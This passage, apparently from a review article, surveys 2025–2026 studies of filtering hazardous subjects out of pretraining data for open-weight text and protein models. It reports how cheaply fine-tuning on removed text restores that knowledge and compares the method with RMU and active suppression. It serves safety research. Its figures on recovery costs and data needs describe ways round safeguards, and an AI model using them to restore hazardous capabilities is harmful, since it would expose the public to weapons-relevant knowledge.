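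O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the team thinks an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise to collect good training text. Dangerous text should be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless papers in the WMDP datasets. For this reason, the team did not release the documents its filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues partly agree, since their estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. They add that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

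The $200,000 figure is a poor estimate of the attacker's costs because it includes the test questions for all three subjects, while the attack used only existing papers. But those papers suited the test unusually well, and worse data would presumably restore less of the score. Nobody in this dispute has measured how recovery depends on data quality, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that question open.

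Both sides can be right, because one considers the cost of the computation needed to restore the knowledge and the other considers the difficulty of getting the data. The computation costs so little that it offers almost no protection, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how hard it is to find and recognise the right text. That could stop an amateur who needs the model because they don't know the subject. It is much less likely to stop a well-funded group with its own biologists, though such a group also needs the model less.

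Restoring the knowledge may take far less text in other settings. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and found that a filtered one-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Actively suppressing the subject during pretraining raised this amount about twentyfold.

### A challenge to the comparison itself

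In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the released filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could vanish or reverse when they wrote the same models in a different but mathematically equivalent form. Their test used three random seeds and stopped after 293 updates, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps.

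The finding still weakens the simplest explanation of the *Deep Ignorance* results, that the filtered model recovers slowly only because it has more to learn. Rosati and colleagues conclude that missing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery, though they accept that filtering may be useful.

The original researchers have also become more cautious in their public statements. When the study came out, one of its two lead authors, Stephen Casper, said in a University of Oxford news release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstated the team's results, in which fine-tuning raised the filtered models' scores.

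In the autumn 2026 comment, which doesn't mention the work of Rosati's group, O'Brien called filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worried that the study had painted "a too rosy picture". He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. In his view, a lasting safeguard would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the hazardous subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. Nobody yet knows how to build one, he says.

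## Does filtering work better or worse as models grow?

The two studies from 2025 each report their main result for one model size, so they don't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might pick up a hazardous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. But a larger unfiltered model learns more too, and it has far more text on the subject to learn from, so the filtered model might fall further behind it. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, as four studies did in 2026.

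### Measuring the gap in computation

Exam scores are a poor way to compare small models with large ones, since a small model may do little better than guessing even without filtering. Rathi and Radford relied mainly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They translated differences in loss into a "compute slowdown" in three steps:

1. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's loss on the forget domain against the computation used to train it.
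2. They trained a filtered model and measured its loss on the same text.
3. They used the plot to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss.

compute slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

A slowdown of 1 means filtering changed nothing. Suppose a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters has a slowdown of 30. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for making the best use of computation, it trains on about 36 billion tokens and uses about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. An unfiltered model needs only a thirtieth of that computation to predict text in the forget domain about as well. Parameters and tokens grow together at this ratio, so each shrinks by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. The unfiltered model would therefore have about 330 million parameters and train on about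 6.6 billion tokens.

The slowdown doesn't measure how much effort an attacker would need, because an attacker starts from a finished model that has already learned grammar and much of the related science, and only has to add the missing subject.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a useful test, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

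The study compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. In "loss masking", the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" does the same but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Token filtering should be more precise than document filtering because medical language is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, according to the researchers' classifier. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, so it discarded a lot of harmless text.

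The difficulty is labelling individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

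Token removal and document filtering both produced larger slowdowns on medical text as model size grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

The 7,000 figure is probably the less reliable of the two. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate seems to require extrapolating below the smallest model. A model trained with removal has also had no training in predicting medical words, which raises its loss sharply, but some of the increase may come more from unfamiliar vocabulary than from missing understanding.

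Exam results also show that filtering works, but they can't be used to confirm the trend with model size. Rathi and Radford gave exams only to the largest models, because the smaller unfiltered ones scored too poorly. Models filtered by either method scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. The two methods differed far less on these questions than their 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns would suggest.

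The filtering methods differed more clearly in the models' written answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. The unfiltered model was correct 10 or 20 times as often as the token-filtered models (the paper gives conflicting figures). One token-filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering had a milder effect.

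Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. In 521-million-parameter models trained with filters that removed 3% to 50% of tokens, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

### Poor labels and late filtering

Before Rathi and Radford added any errors, the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. When they flipped more labels at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further increases had less effect.

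A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious. This filters out nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, the trade-off from this approach improved as models grew, though the more aggressive filters lowered performance on everything. The largest model tested had 521 million parameters, well below the size at which a model might learn a subject from a handful of missed documents.

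Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so filtering only the last part of the corpus is a poor substitute for filtering all of it.

### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

Earlier work on toxic text suggested that a model needs some exposure to a subject to handle it properly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when trained to respond with a single special token instead of a written refusal.

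The researchers suggest that a token-filtered model can easily learn to refuse medical questions because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This distinction helps less with toxicity, since rude text uses mostly ordinary words. If they are right, the model should have trouble distinguishing topics within medicine, and in another test the token-filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole field, but not to answer some questions within it and refuse others.

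### Larger text models, and models of proteins

The trend continues in larger text models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied GRAM, which works much like selective gradient masking but gives each of several subjects its own removable parameters. One training run can then produce a version with virology knowledge for approved users and a version without it for everyone else. They used data filtering as the standard that GRAM should match.

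The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect, and a lower ratio means that it had a larger effect. As the models grew, the ratio fell on the subjects that filtering targeted, while performance on the subjects to keep stayed close to the unfiltered model's. Filtering in this series targeted cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp but kept virology, so the result extends the trend to new subjects but not to biology. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

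Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the trend. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning general language patterns, which it can learn just as well from filtered text. A larger model has already learned those patterns and improves by learning the subject itself, which only the unfiltered model can do.

Filtering achieved little in a test where the filter missed much of the hazardous text. With labels on only half of the training data, a filtered 400-million-parameter model had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the forget domains, while GRAM reached 0.60 with the same labels. Document filtering for a larger model would therefore still need to catch most of the hazardous text.

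Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models train on amino acid sequences rather than text and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The filters removed viral proteins, and the broadest also removed close relatives of those proteins.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored by correlation with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The two improved almost equally on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins widened because the unfiltered model improved faster, which fits the explanation from Roland's group.

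However, the effect varied between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, while the ranking of mutations in the influenza family hardly changed. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove there than in other families.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even the most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so the difficulty of finding it offers less protection than it might for text about weapons.

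### Does a bigger gap take longer to close?

The studies agree much less about fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their models on medical papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. They compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a post-training safeguard introduced alongside the WMDP benchmark. RMU works much like circuit breaking, but pushes the model's activations for text from the domain to be forgotten towards a random direction.

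At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo as RMU did. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. The figure for document filtering is far below the more than tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues reported. As models grew, RMU weakened faster than filtering did, so filtering's advantage over RMU increased. But every method took less fine-tuning to undo in larger models, as a share of their pretraining.

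Glarou and Jaggi used the same pretraining corpus, the same stand-in subject and much the same attack on models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. They also tested active suppression, a way to make filtering more durable. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the documents that the filter had removed to take one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This added about 2% to the training compute. The table shows how much training on medical papers, in millions of tokens, brought each model back to the unfiltered model's loss.

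| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Document filtering became, if anything, slightly easier to undo as the models grew. Undoing it in the largest model took 100,000 tokens, the length of perhaps ten to twenty research papers. Leftover medical text is unlikely to explain this, because the filter removed 99% of medical documents in a test.

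Suppression scaled much better, but even the 2.09 million tokens needed at the largest size are only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens. The largest model also had weaker suppression and stronger token filtering, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In a longer attack, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared by the end.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested RMU, but they applied it to a model they had already filtered. At the largest size, undoing the combination took about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone. This result measures how much RMU adds to filtering. It doesn't show which method is stronger, so it doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's result.

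In the other two studies, larger filtered models seem to be more resistant to recovering the filtered knowledge. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each forget domain, and the larger filtered models recovered less. In the protein models, recovery took more computation as size increased. Maiwald and colleagues report that the tokens needed for recovery also rose as a share of pretraining tokens, contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding.

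### Different yardsticks

Much of this conflict could come from the units. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, while pretraining grew from about 2.3 billion to 20.6 billion tokens. Resistance therefore looks nearly constant when measured in tokens, but falls roughly twelvefold when measured as a share of pretraining tokens. Maiwald's team avoided this ambiguity by training every model on the same 315 billion tokens, but their small models then had far more training for their size than the text models did.

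The fixed attack in Roland's study has the opposite problem, because it became weaker in relative terms as the models grew. Half a million tokens is equal to about 22% of the text on each forget domain that the smallest unfiltered model was trained on, but only 0.2% for the largest. The researchers give this as one reason that the attack recovered less knowledge in larger models.

The protein result is also less clear at the top of the range than the dollar figures suggest. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. But the larger model uses about four times as much computation per token. After adjusting for that, the two ranges overlap, so the larger model may not have needed more data.

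The studies also define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to biology questions and compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model that received the same fine-tuning. The two medical studies measured loss and compared it with that of an unfiltered model without fine-tuning, which is an easier target.

Loss can also fall for reasons that have little to do with medicine. The researchers trained the medical models on web pages but fine-tuned and tested the filtered ones on scientific papers. Fine-tuning on a few papers may teach a filtered model how such papers are written, which would lower its loss before it had learned much medicine. The unfiltered model in the comparison had no such fine-tuning. This probably explains part of the very fast recovery, though nobody has measured how much. Roland's team reduced the problem by including ordinary scientific papers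 in every model's training data.

On balance, there is good evidence that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, at least up to 5 billion parameters. There is no comparable evidence that document filtering becomes harder to undo in larger models.

### What is known about frontier models?

The models in these experiments are far smaller than commercial models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By a rough calculation, pretraining it took about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the largest model in Roland's series.

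Extending the trend that far is risky. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material that a search tool puts in its prompt. They think filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out a subject from scratch would reason about it at length, giving a monitoring system more to detect. Monitoring helps only if the reasoning is visible and the model isn't open-weight.

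Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering, but this may not remove weapons-related science. Reflection, for example, removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data. The company leaves filters for particular harms to future work and doesn't quantify the effect of its existing filtering. It tested the finished model for biological and chemical risks, but such tests can't separate the effects of filtering from those of the later safety training.

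Measuring the effect directly would require pretraining a second model on unfiltered data, which is very expensive at this scale. This comparison is more practical for specialised models. Maiwald and colleagues cite ESM3-open, a released protein model whose developers excluded many viral proteins from its training data. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins became substantially worse, while those for other proteins changed little. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. An outside team improved some of the restricted abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, but couldn't tell how much of the filter's effect they had reversed because they had no unfiltered version to compare.
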